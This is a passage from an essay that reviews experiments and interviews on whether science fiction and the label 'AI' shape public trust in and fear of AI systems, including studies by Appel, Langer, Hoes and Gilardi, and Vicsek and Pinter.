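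The film had no detectable effect on willingness to use a robot. Students who had seen it scored 0.16 points higher than the others, and a gap of that size would appear by chance more than half the time. Two weeks later it was 0.12 points. Appel and colleagues nevertheless connect the film to willingness through a chain of three steps:

| Step | Straight after the film | Two weeks later | What decided who was where |
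|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the robot film goes with a clearer idea of such robots | 1.00 | 0.97 | Chance |
| Each extra point of clarity goes with a better fit with oneself | 0.38 | 0.39 | The students' own views |
| Each extra point of fit goes with more willingness to use one | 0.79 | 0.85 | The students' own views |

Multiplying the three numbers for the first session gives 0.30, which is the film's "indirect effect" on willingness. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.70, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. But only the first step is experimental. Students who already liked the idea of robot carers may have thought about them more and so had a clearer idea of them. The last step, from fit to willingness, may also be doubtful, because the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.82, which suggests that they measured much the same thing. One question about fit asked whether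 students were reluctant to imagine robots supporting old people, and one about willingness asked whether they could imagine using such a robot when they were old.

The total effect is only 0.16, despite an indirect effect of 0.30, because other paths in the statistical model offset part of it. Among students with equally clear ideas, those who had seen *Robot & Frank* felt that robots fitted them 0.30 points less well. Multiplied by 0.79, that difference lowers the total by about 0.24, while two smaller paths raise it by 0.10. The negative path is too uncertain to count as a finding, but leaving it out makes the film look more persuasive than it was. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may also put some people off.

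They also note, correctly, that their sample may have been too small to detect the total effect. If the true effect on willingness were 0.16 points, the study would need roughly a thousand students to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore can't rule out a small effect on willingness. It does show that after watching a single film, people can feel for at least two weeks that they know what a certain kind of robot is for. This supports the claim that some of what people think about machines comes from stories. However, the questions were about the kind of robot in the film, so the results don't show whether anyone applied what they learned to a chatbot.

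### A story before meeting an android

For *Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, Mara, Appel and colleagues recruited 75 visitors, aged 17 to 68, at the Ars Electronica Center, a museum in Linz, Austria. None of them had met Telenoid, a puppet-sized android. At the entrance, the researchers randomly assigned each visitor to read a one-page science fiction story about Telenoid, a one-page leaflet about it, or nothing. The story and the leaflet gave the same information about how the robot looked, what it did and what it was for. Each visitor then sat on a sofa with the robot on their lap and talked with it for five minutes.

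The visitors rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7:

| What the visitor read first | How useful Telenoid is | Willingness to get and use one |
|---|---|---|
| The story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
| The leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

The differences are fairly large. Willingness differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between the story and the leaflet (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Because people were randomly assigned, the effect on willingness can be estimated directly, without the chain of correlations that the student experiment needed.

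A second article, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), reports how uncanny the robot seemed. It appears to describe the same 75 visitors, so it shouldn't count as a second experiment. According to OnFiction (2015), a blog on the psychology of fiction, people who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than those who had read the leaflet or nothing.

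Since the leaflet contained the same information, Mara and colleagues attribute the effect to the story form. That is plausible, but they used only one story and one leaflet, and the story may have been better written. The visitors also gave their ratings within minutes, so we don't know whether the effect lasted.

A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that Telenoid is a communication device. A museum employee controlled it and asked the visitors questions through it, so they were judging a device operated by a person. The story was also about Telenoid itself, whereas the shared-name argument depends on people carrying ideas from HAL to an unrelated chatbot.

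### How people separate fiction from fact

Other experiments have tested whether people take facts from stories. In studies that Appel and colleagues summarise, people read stories containing true and false information, then soon afterwards used both kinds to answer a quiz about the real world. Rapp and colleagues found in 2014 that people relied on such information less when the story had a fantastic setting. If this applies to AI, people should learn more from a film about a robot in an ordinary kitchen than from one about a computer on a spaceship, such as HAL.

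A story's effects can also be hard to guess from its message. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports that, across three experiments, dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not lower their trust in politics, although people commonly assume that it does. A researcher who asked only about trust would have concluded that the stories had no effect. Studies that ask only whether people like or fear AI could miss effects in the same way.

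People's attitudes to a robot also seem to depend on whether they believe it is fictional. In her doctoral thesis, *Attitudes toward robots*, Naneva (2021) presented identical robots as fictional to some people and as real to others. Those who thought the robots were real reported more positive attitudes to them, and to robots in general. Implicit attitudes, which psychologists infer from indirect measures instead of asking, showed no such difference. In a second experiment, she showed people pictures of either fictional or real robots. Attitudes to the real robots were again more positive, but this time only on implicit measures.

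The switch between measures makes it hard to say exactly what changed. Still, the first result fits part of the shared-name argument, because what people thought about particular robots affected what they said about robots in general. It also shows that people don't treat fictional and real robots as interchangeable, even though both are called "robots".

### Film questions before weapons questions

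In the title of their 2018 article on autonomous weapons, the political scientists Young and Carpenter ask whether science fiction influences political fact, but they didn't show anyone a film. According to Pintér's *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, the polling company YouGov put their questions to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in 2013. Young and Carpenter explain their results on the website Good Authority.

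They tested by experiment whether people objected more to these weapons when the question called them "killer robots", and whether it mattered if people had just been thinking about science fiction. For the second test, half the sample answered the questions about weapons after reporting which science fiction films and series they had seen, and half answered them before. Neither change had a significant effect on opposition in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already found that support for a ban stayed the same whether or not the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She concluded that people are afraid of the weapons themselves rather than the label.

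In a separate result, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Pintér adds that viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more opposed than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. These are only correlations, because people weren't randomly assigned what to watch, and someone who already distrusts armed machines may enjoy films in which they go wrong. Other studies have found correlations in both directions. In a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans that Pintér describes, people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, whereas Riek and colleagues found that people who had seen more robot films disliked robots less.

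Among the keenest viewers, opposition to the weapons was even stronger when the film questions came first. The question order was random, so thinking about films may have made these fans more hostile to the weapons. This is what we would expect if a reminder of science fiction affects only people who know plenty of it. But the fans were a small part of the sample, and differences within subgroups sometimes arise by chance. The reminder was also a list of films, which is far stronger than seeing the letters "AI" on a product.

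Young and Carpenter suggest that films about evil AI have no measurable effect on people other than fans, but their experiment can't establish that. It tested the effect of reminding people of the films, and the Terminator had already been part of popular culture for almost thirty years when YouGov surveyed the sample in 2013. If the films had frightened everyone in the 1980s and 1990s, the half that got the reminder and the half that didn't would still have given the same answers.

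### Newer experiments with students and office assistants

Since ChatGPT's release, researchers have done little to repeat the film experiments with AI in place of robots. In the closest attempt that Pintér describes, a 2024 study by Kumar and Rukmini, 128 engineering students watched science fiction films, read an article about people and robots, and then answered questions. Of the students, 77.3% believed that mechanisation would fundamentally change the world by 2030, and nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic.

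These figures are high, but every student had seen the films, and Pintér points out that nobody knows what they thought beforehand. Engineering students in 2024 had many other reasons to expect big changes by 2030. In the 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues, 19% of Americans thought AI could take over the world, but that survey asked different people a different question before chatbots became popular. The gap between 19% and nearly half therefore can't measure the effect of the films.

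Very short invented scenarios are a better test of how ideas about one machine spread to others. In the first of two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people read about the actions of a single workplace assistant, either a chatbot or a human, and then gave their views of such assistants as a group. In the second, the assistant had a name, and people judged AIs and humans in general. The conclusion, stated in the subtitle, is that humans judge all AIs for the actions of one.

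The shared-name argument depends on people generalising in this way, from one invented machine to the rest. But a hypothetical office chatbot is much more like real software than Skynet is, and people may generalise from it because they think it is typical. The experimenters also didn't compare the label "AI" with any other, so the result can't show whether people generalised because of the label.

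### Telling people what a chatbot wants

Stories often reveal a machine's motives, as when HAL kills to protect its mission. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of describing a chatbot's motives to people before they use it. They told each of 310 people one of three things about a chatbot that offered mental health support: that it cared about them, that it had no motives, or that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. Each person then talked with the chatbot for about half an hour. Half of each group used a version that ran on GPT-3, a large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, the rule-based program from the 1960s.

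Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that 88% of people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People in the caring group also rated its advice more highly, although the program was the same. The differences were larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so people's beliefs depended on the software as well as on what they had been told.

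The experimenters' warning about this chatbot convinced fewer than half of its users, so a film about some other machine would probably convince even fewer. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggests that the warning made people form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they were given. Because the researchers gave every group a statement, it is hard to say how much the friendly statement raised people's opinions and how much the hostile one lowered them.

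The conversations also changed. People who believed the chatbot cared about them wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly in return. When people expected manipulation, the tone became more negative as the conversation went on. A belief picked up from a story could therefore be partly self-fulfilling. A user who thinks of HAL and writes suspiciously may get colder replies and take them as confirmation.

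Pattie Maes, the senior researcher, told Zewe that even the name people give AI can have an enormous impact on how well these systems work. The experiment didn't test that, because it varied the AI's described motives but not its name. It also differed from watching a film, because participants had good reason to treat the experimenters' description as information about the program in front of them, while a cinema audience knows that HAL is fictional.

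### Headlines about the end of the world

Some critics worry that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm it already does. Nader and colleagues suspected that films have a similar effect after finding that people who thought entertainment was realistic were less concerned about jobs and surveillance. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea with news headlines in three experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, with 1,500 from the UK. A comparison group saw no headlines, and everyone else saw five with short opening texts, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not style.

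The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one person in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

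The experiments found no consistent sign of distraction. In the first, the same headlines slightly increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline significance after correction. This came closest to supporting the critics, but the larger third experiment did not find this effect. Whatever headlines people had read, they considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

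These headline experiments are much larger than any that used a film, and they make it less likely that a frightening story would crowd out everyday worries. But a headline takes seconds to read, while a film holds the viewer's attention for two hours and may leave her thinking only about killer robots. Headlines also look like news, so someone who accepts a warning from what appears to be the New York Times may dismiss the same idea in *The Terminator*.

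Longer texts can change opinions too. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 815 Americans, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, in which 97 people read excerpts from three articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence for the first change was very strong. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the wording of the later ones may have led to gloomier answers. The results were inconclusive on whether the readers had become more worried about losing control of AI, the fear people most often blame on films.

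The other 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some articles used anthropomorphic language, such as saying that models "think", while others explained the same content in terms of mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to almost every opinion the researchers measured, whereas reading alarming claims about AI had changed people's opinions in a single session. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects of wording could still build up over years of reading.

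### One film after a lifetime of films

The same caution applies to all of these experiments, especially those that use films. The students who watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* were the comparison group, but they too had grown up with *Star Wars* and *The Terminator*. The experiment measured the effect of one more film on people who had already seen many. Cultivation theory is about the cumulative effect of years of viewing, and researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up without seeing robots on screen. A weak result from a single film is therefore poor evidence about the effect a lifetime of films may have had.

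A strong result straight after a story doesn't show that the change in opinion will last. Appel and colleagues waited about two weeks, but in the other experiments people answered in the same session. The change might fade or grow after that. Mara and colleagues cite earlier research in which stories became more persuasive with time, possibly because people remember an idea for longer than they remember that it came from fiction.

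The direction of the effects depends on the material. A friendly story made museum visitors keener on an android, while alarming headlines made survey participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Appel and colleagues accept that a film in which a dangerous machine punishes human arrogance might have produced more negative results than *Robot & Frank*. It is therefore unwise to generalize about the effect of science fiction. There is also a gap in the evidence, because critics of AI's name mostly worry about HAL and Skynet, while both controlled experiments with robot stories used a helpful machine with a body.

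An experiment that addressed their worry would assign a large and varied group of adults to watch *The Terminator*, *Her* or a film without machines. Some months later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, researchers would ask them whether a chatbot they use has aims of its own, whether it could be lying to them and whether they would let it read their email. A second group of people who had never used a chatbot, who are getting hard to find by late 2026, would help show whether films matter more to people without that experience.

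## Experiments that change only the name of a system

A name is easier to test than a film, because a researcher can describe the same program to everyone and change only what it is called. These experiments are also cheap to run, so most have hundreds of participants, far more than the controlled experiments with robot stories. They are directly relevant to the claim that the effect comes from the name.

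### Ten names for the same kind of program

Journalists, policymakers and researchers use many terms for programs that make decisions about people, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) starts from the concern that, if the term affects what people think, two studies of the same program could disagree just because they called it different things.

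In the first of two studies, 397 people each saw one of ten terms (about 40 people per term) and rated what they thought such a system was like. The table gives the share of the variation in their ratings that the term accounted for.

| What people rated | Share due to the term |
|---|---|
| How familiar the system is | 44% |
| How tangible it is | 36% |
| How competent it is | 18% |
| How human-like it is | 14% |

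The share would be 100% if everyone who saw the same term gave the same answer and the answers differed between terms. It would be about 2% even if the terms made no difference, because the averages of ten small groups always differ slightly by chance. All four effects are therefore real, but the two largest are the least interesting, since a robot is obviously easier to touch than a statistical model.

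The last row matters more for the shared-name argument. People credited "artificial intelligence" with more human traits than most of the other terms, as the argument implies they would. But the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" could lead someone who had never seen a film to give the same ratings.

Langer and colleagues also asked whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, and the term made no significant difference to the answers. People may have thought of "artificial intelligence" as more human-like without expecting it to do any particular job better. This counts against the third link in the argument, from the general idea to a particular program, but not decisively. With 40 people per term, a comparison of two terms would miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation about two times in three.

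### Rating calls and assigning work

In the second study, Langer and colleagues described workplace decisions to 622 people and varied the name of the system that made the decisions. When the system rated an employee's calls, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model". The average trust score was 2.48 for "artificial intelligence" and 3.04 for "robot".

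The name "artificial intelligence" was a disadvantage when the system rated calls, but when the system assigned work to employees, it scored 4.94 and earned more trust than "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model". The job mattered far more than the name: trust in "artificial intelligence" differed by 2.46 points between the two jobs, over four times the gap between "robot" and "artificial intelligence" for rating calls.

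This reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the name reminds people of HAL. HAL murders its crew, which gives people no more reason to trust a system with drawing up a rota than with judging someone's phone manner. Audiences may trust computers with schedules but not with employees because film computers are good at logic and bad at understanding people. But nobody predicted this beforehand, and a supporter of the argument could have used Data or Samantha to explain the opposite result just as easily.

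A simpler explanation is that the name makes a program sound powerful. People may welcome a powerful program that assigns work but resent one that judges a colleague. Oddly, though, they responded less favourably to the name with more human associations when the job seemed to need more human understanding. "Artificial intelligence" evidently didn't make them think of a sympathetic listener.

### Why "robot" did better than "AI"

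Langer and colleagues found that people thought a "robot" less human-like, more tangible and more controllable than an "artificial intelligence", and then trusted it more to rate calls. If words take their meaning from stories, "robot" should instead be the worst name, because Čapek's play introduced it for creatures that destroy humanity and many film characters have been robots since.

The most likely reason is that people have had a century to attach the word "robot" to real machines. A factory arm or a robot vacuum cleaner is a physical object that does one job and has an off switch. *General attitudes toward AI* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), part of a survey of 2,000 Americans, provides some evidence that people connect the word with such machines. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four terms and asked which of ten technologies used it. Among those given "robotics", 68% ticked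 industrial robots and 62% ticked social robots that can interact with humans. "Robotics" isn't quite the same word as "robot", and the respondents were choosing from a list, but factory machines were at least as good an example to them as social robots.

"Robot" can do better than "AI" for one job at work, but it isn't a reassuring word in general. In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon collected words related to AI from 705 people, then tested with 552 others how the words affected anxiety about AI. People had a more positive view of "computers" than of "robots" or "new technologies".

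The word "computer" also poses a problem for the argument that a shared name is enough to transfer fear from a film to a product. *2001* and *WarGames* both call their machines computers, but people have spent decades using computers for email and tax returns, and the word now seems to be among the least alarming in the field.

A supporter of the shared-name argument can accept all this by claiming only that stories supply a word's meaning while people have little else to attach it to. Real machines then gradually replace the fictional ones. On this view, "AI" in 2021 was roughly where "computer" was in 1968. Simon expected something similar when he said the name would become idiomatic. Unlike the simple version, this claim can be tested, because it predicts that the gap between "AI" and duller names should shrink as people use more AI systems.

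Films could be used to explain either result, which weakens another possible defence, that characters such as R2-D2 and WALL-E have made robots likeable. If people had distrusted "robot", the Terminator would have served as the explanation.

### Which products people count as AI

The four-term experiment also shows where people draw the boundaries of AI. All ten technologies on the list used AI or machine learning, so a well-informed person could have ticked every one under either term. These are the percentages for six of them, from the survey's *Topline questionnaire*:

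| Technology | "AI" | "Machine learning" | "Automation" | "Robotics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% | 59% | 64% | 62% |
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 59% | 67% | 45% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 53% | 68% | 60% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 37% | 65% | 68% |
| Google Search | 36% | 45% | 52% | 22% |
| Film and book recommendations | 28% | 38% | 45% | 18% |

The term made a significant difference for all of the ten technologies except social robots, according to the survey's *Additional data analysis results*. People given "automation" ticked about one more item than those given "AI".

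At first sight, the "AI" column seems to reflect the influence of films. People applied the term to machines that talk or drive themselves, but not to a search engine that had used AI for years. This would also fit Bogost's view that products fall short of a standard set by science fiction.

The results for "machine learning" make that reading doubtful. Social robots and virtual assistants were again the most common choices, at 59% each, though no famous film character is called "machine learning". Zhang and Dafoe mention a 2017 poll in which only 9% of the British public had heard of the term. If Americans were equally unfamiliar with it, most respondents must have guessed, and a machine's resemblance to a person in holding conversations was apparently enough for them to choose it.

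The two columns differ most at the bottom, where "machine learning" scored about ten points higher for search and recommendations. Something about the name "AI" made people less willing to apply it to software that works unseen. Films may be one reason, and another possible reason is what *General attitudes toward AI* calls the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding a technology as AI once it is commonplace. The figures are also quite noisy. Even among people asked about "robotics", more than a third did not tick social robots, and the researchers found that such omissions correlated with inattention.

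The same survey included a separate experiment on policy, in which each person said whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. The share who agreed was 84% for AI and 82% for robots. The differences between the three versions were small enough to be due to chance.

This experiment, one of the few to test how a name affects a policy opinion, doesn't refute Kaplan's suggestion that people would worry less if AI had a less spooky name. "Robots" is hardly less spooky than "AI", and almost nobody objects to careful management, so changing the name could have had little effect. A better test would use a rule with clear drawbacks, such as a ban, and a dull name, such as "automated statistical software".

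### Human-like and mechanical descriptions

Critics of the name "AI" usually also object to words such as "thinks" and "knows". Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether such language makes people trust a product more in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. Their co-author Bender has long argued against describing software in human terms.

The researchers invented 16 products in eight pairs, including two personal assistants, two tools for lawyers and two kinds of drone. They wrote two short advertisements for each product. One used human-like language, in which the product might know, decide, tell users things or have neurons, and the other described the same job in mechanical language. Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs and chose the product they trusted more in each. In every pair, one randomly chosen product was described in human-like language and the other in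 mechanical language.

When people thought of themselves as users, they chose the human-like descriptions 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%. They also chose them 51% of the time when asked which product would give better results for users in general. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The result is more convincing because Bender and her colleagues had reason to expect a preference for human-like language.

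Some products were exceptions. People tended to prefer the human-like versions of the recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in one of the two studies they preferred the mechanical versions of the drones. The preference for mechanical drones disappeared when the researchers tried a different kind of human-like wording. With so many comparisons, a few significant results were likely to appear by chance.

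One of the assistants, Cameron, is especially relevant because its descriptions differed partly in the name itself. The human-like version was "powered by artificial intelligence" and the mechanical one "powered by automatic pattern matching". The printed counts from the first study show how it did:

- Of the 161 people who read about a human-like Cameron and a mechanical rival, 81 (50%) chose Cameron.
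- Of the 158 who read about a mechanical Cameron and a human-like rival, 61 (39%) chose it.

On these figures, the term "artificial intelligence" did not harm Cameron and may have helped. But both advertisements changed between the two groups, and each contained other human-like words, so the result can't be attributed to the name alone.

The participants' comments are the best evidence that the name matters to at least some people. Someone who read the mechanical advertisement doubted that Cameron would catch every urgent email, but wrote that with personal data "I'd trust it more than any AI." This person had not realised that automatic pattern matching was AI. Another chose a legal program partly because "this one doesn't use neural networks", though the researchers had only changed the term to "weighted networks". Both behaved like the imaginary patient who would accept an X-ray program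 if the hospital called it image-scoring software. But only a few participants made such comments, which don't show where their dislike of AI came from.

The comments also show a drawback of plain language. A person who avoids AI might sign up for a "pattern matching" service without realizing that it is AI. Inie and colleagues consider this a significant risk, even though they prefer such language themselves.

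Participants had to choose between two products, and many explained that they distrusted both and had picked the less worrying one. A word that lowered trust in both products equally would not have affected the results. The experiment therefore measures which description people prefer, but provides little evidence of how much they trust AI.

In two other experiments, the wording around the name had little effect. Hou and colleagues found almost no effect from human-like language in articles about language models. They cite a 2025 experiment by Dorsch and Deroy in which describing a car's AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable" made no overall difference to people's judgements. Neither experiment settles whether the name itself has an effect, because Dorsch and Deroy varied an adjective, and even the mechanical version of the articles included the phrase "today's AI boom".

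### Names since ChatGPT

Langer and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2021, when few people had held a conversation with a program they knew as AI. The study since then that comes closest to a replication is *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* by Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026). They asked people to predict stock prices, which have a correct answer, and to judge romantic attraction, which is more a matter of opinion. In their first study, 115 people said whose advice they would prefer. In the second, 568 people each received advice from a system that was given one of several names.

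The second study measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice after reading it, which is more informative than a trust rating because it measures behaviour. If someone first estimates a share price at $100, receives advice of $140 and settles on $110, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight of the advice is 0.25. People gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot" for both kinds of task.

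Films probably don't explain why the name measurably changed what people did. "Chatbot" is the everyday word for a product, and HAL and Skynet, the machines that critics worry about, are never called chatbots. The word could have acquired a poor reputation from customer-service chatbots that misunderstood questions, or from news about chatbots inventing facts. It may also simply suggest chatting, which may not seem like a good reason to buy shares.

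*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages changed people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label didn't make them less persuasive.

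If "AI" made readers think of a scheming machine, they should have resisted persuasion. Two features of the experiment could have hidden some resistance. The label included the word "expert", which may have offset any suspicion, and a machine has no obvious motive to deceive anyone about student-athletes' pay.

Meanwhile, people's associations with the name "AI" have changed. Pew Research Center (2025) has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure had risen 14 points to 52%, too fast for old films to explain. In June 2025 it was 50%.

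News is a more likely cause than personal use. In December 2022, 41% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they interacted with AI at least once a day, but in February 2024, 34% did. Americans can't have used less AI in the year after ChatGPT appeared, so some had probably stopped counting maps and film recommendations once "AI" had come to mean chatbots. A 2021 result about the effect of the name may no longer hold, because the name now brings different things to mind.

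### From a name to a film

If people trusted a "statistical model" to sort X-rays but refused the same program when it was called "AI", films might be the reason, but so might reports of chatbots making things up, exaggerated advertisements, or a bad experience with an AI assistant at work.

None of these experiments varied both the name and people's exposure to fiction, which would be necessary to tell the explanations apart. Young and Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons came closest, but it only reminded people of films they already knew.

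A decisive test needs a story that nobody knows yet. The experimenter could commission a short film about a machine with an invented weakness, such as making more mistakes when people are watching it. No news report or advertisement has made this claim about AI, so viewers who later believe it of real software must have got it from the film or guessed it. A comparison group that hasn't seen the film would show how much is guesswork.

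Half the participants would watch this film, in which the characters call the machine "an AI". The other half would watch a film of similar length and quality with no machine in it. A month later, in what appears to be an unrelated survey, everyone would read a description of a program that sorts X-rays. The description would be the same for everyone except for the program's name, which would be "AI" for half of each group and "a statistical model" for the rest. Participants would then rate from 1 to 5 how likely the program is to make more mistakes when hospital staff watch it work.

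The important number is how much more the film affects answers about "AI" than answers about the "statistical model":

*D* = (AI, after the film − AI, after the other film) − (model, after the film − model, after the other film)

If the film raises the average rating for "AI" from 2.0 to 2.6, and the rating for the "statistical model" from 2.0 to 2.1, then *D* is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The competing explanations predict different patterns:

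| Explanation | Effect of the film on "AI" | Effect of the film on "statistical model" | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared name carries ideas from the film | Large | Small or none | Above zero |
| Stories change ideas about machines in general | Some | About the same | Zero |
| The name matters because of its plain meaning, news or use | None | None | Zero |

In the last case, people might still answer differently about "AI" and the "statistical model", but they would do so whichever film they had seen. Existing experiments on names can't distinguish this pattern from an effect of fiction.

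A further version of the experiment would have the characters say "the computer" instead of "AI" in half the copies of the film. If the name causes the effect, this change should remove most of the film's influence on people's views of "AI", even though the plot and the machine are the same. That result would rule out the possibility that people link "AI" with any clever machine on a screen, whatever the characters call it.

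Detecting *D* takes many participants because *D* is a difference between two differences, and each of the four averages adds error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *D* of 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all. That is four times as many as a comparison of two names would need to detect a difference of the same size, but less than a third of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their experiments with headlines.

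By late 2026, some participants would also know that a program for sorting X-rays is AI, even if the description doesn't call it that. They would apply the idea from the film to the program under either name, which would move *D* towards zero and make the name look less important than it is. The experimenter should ask at the end whether the program was an example of AI, and expect a larger *D* among people who saw "statistical model" and answered no. That comparison would no longer be fully randomised, since people who recognise AI under another name probably already know more about it.

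## Interviews about films and the future of AI

In interviews, people explain their answers, so researchers can hear how they use films in their reasoning. A trust rating of 2.48 doesn't show whether the person who gave it was thinking of HAL, a news report or a bad day at work. One person may cite *The Terminator* as a forecast, another as a joke, and a third as an example of what won't happen. Counting mentions would miss these differences, which the sociologist William Gamson called "effects in use". People draw on the media in conversation, but the media don't determine what they conclude.

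### Sixty students in Budapest

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports the most detailed interviews on AI. The researchers interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, none of whom studied a technical subject or worked in IT. Half the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and half between October 2024 and February 2025.

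The interviewers first asked each student what AI and robots brought to mind. They then asked the student to imagine a very bad long-term future and a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. This separation is useful because someone who can describe a robot war in detail may not believe it will happen.

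Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction before anyone asked them about it. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked the genre, so at least 35 of those 50 mentioned it without saying they liked it. In *Scary Robots*, only 14 of 622 people mentioned fiction when they described AI to an imagined friend. The students talked for much longer, and the interviewers had asked them about the distant future, which nobody can describe from experience. People seem to mention films much more often when they wonder what AI might become than when they say what it is.

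Eight students said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, yet seven of them (88%) had mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may draw on stories even when they think stories don't influence them. But 43 of the 52 students who didn't deny science fiction's influence (83%) also mentioned it. Since students mentioned it about equally often whether or not they denied its influence, a mention alone is poor evidence of influence.

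### Detailed disasters and vague improvements

When an interviewer asked one student to imagine a very bad future, he described flames, people running away and a war between humans and robots, followed by a dictatorship of machines. He added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third of the students used a film title as shorthand and trusted the interviewer to know the rest. One woman's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Another woman feared a nonviolent disaster in which robots would do everything and leave people sitting at home with no purpose, as in *WALL-E*.

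The good futures were far less detailed. One student said that healthcare and education "would be much better" and that every country would be safer. Others imagined robots that washed the dishes, or a house that responded to spoken commands. Convenience was by far the most common theme, and many of these futures were hardly different from the present.

Only a few students found a good future in a film, and they named *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. These are odd choices. In *Elysium*, for example, the rich live on a space station with machines that cure any disease, while everyone else lives on a ruined Earth. To describe a good future, some students used the pleasant scenes at the start of a film, before anything goes wrong.

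Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap": people can describe bad futures with AI much more easily and fully than good ones. They attribute the gap to a shortage of stories rather than a lack of hope. People describing a disaster can borrow a plot that already has a turning point and a role for everyone, but people describing a good society have to make one up.

This can be consistent with the counts of films and novels, in which helpful machines are about as common as dangerous ones, because a story can put a likeable robot in a bleak future. WALL-E is likeable, but he lives on an Earth that people have buried in rubbish and left.

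It is less clear that films cause people to imagine disasters in detail and improvements only vaguely. One student pointed out that a world where everyone is happy offers little drama, which would also be true of a story he invented himself. An interviewer could test this by asking the same people about a technology with few famous films, such as genetically modified crops. If their answers followed the same pattern, the cause would be something more general than stories about AI.

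The wording of the questions may also have led people to think of *The Terminator*. In one printed exchange, the interviewer asks for "a very negative future" to which "robots and artificial intelligence contribute". Because the interviewers asked about robots and AI together, the answers can't show what "AI" alone would have brought to mind.

### What the students expected

Few of the students believed in the disasters they had described. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the others found some truth in it, though one complained that the truth was "terribly amplified". Those who thought the darkest scenarios were possible typically put them 100 to 200 years away. The students could describe the disasters best, but they found it more likely that robots would make daily life a little easier.

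One woman said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't think it would happen like that. People in an interview have half an hour or more to correct a first impression. A patient who has ten seconds to accept or refuse an X-ray program might act on that impression instead, and interviews can't rule this out.

Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew about machine takeovers from friends or from jokes on the internet. People also encounter the film through news coverage. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the group first talked about risks from AI, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". Studies that compare people who have seen a film with people who haven't would count the student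 who hasn't seen Terminator as unexposed. If there are many like him, these studies will underestimate the film's influence.

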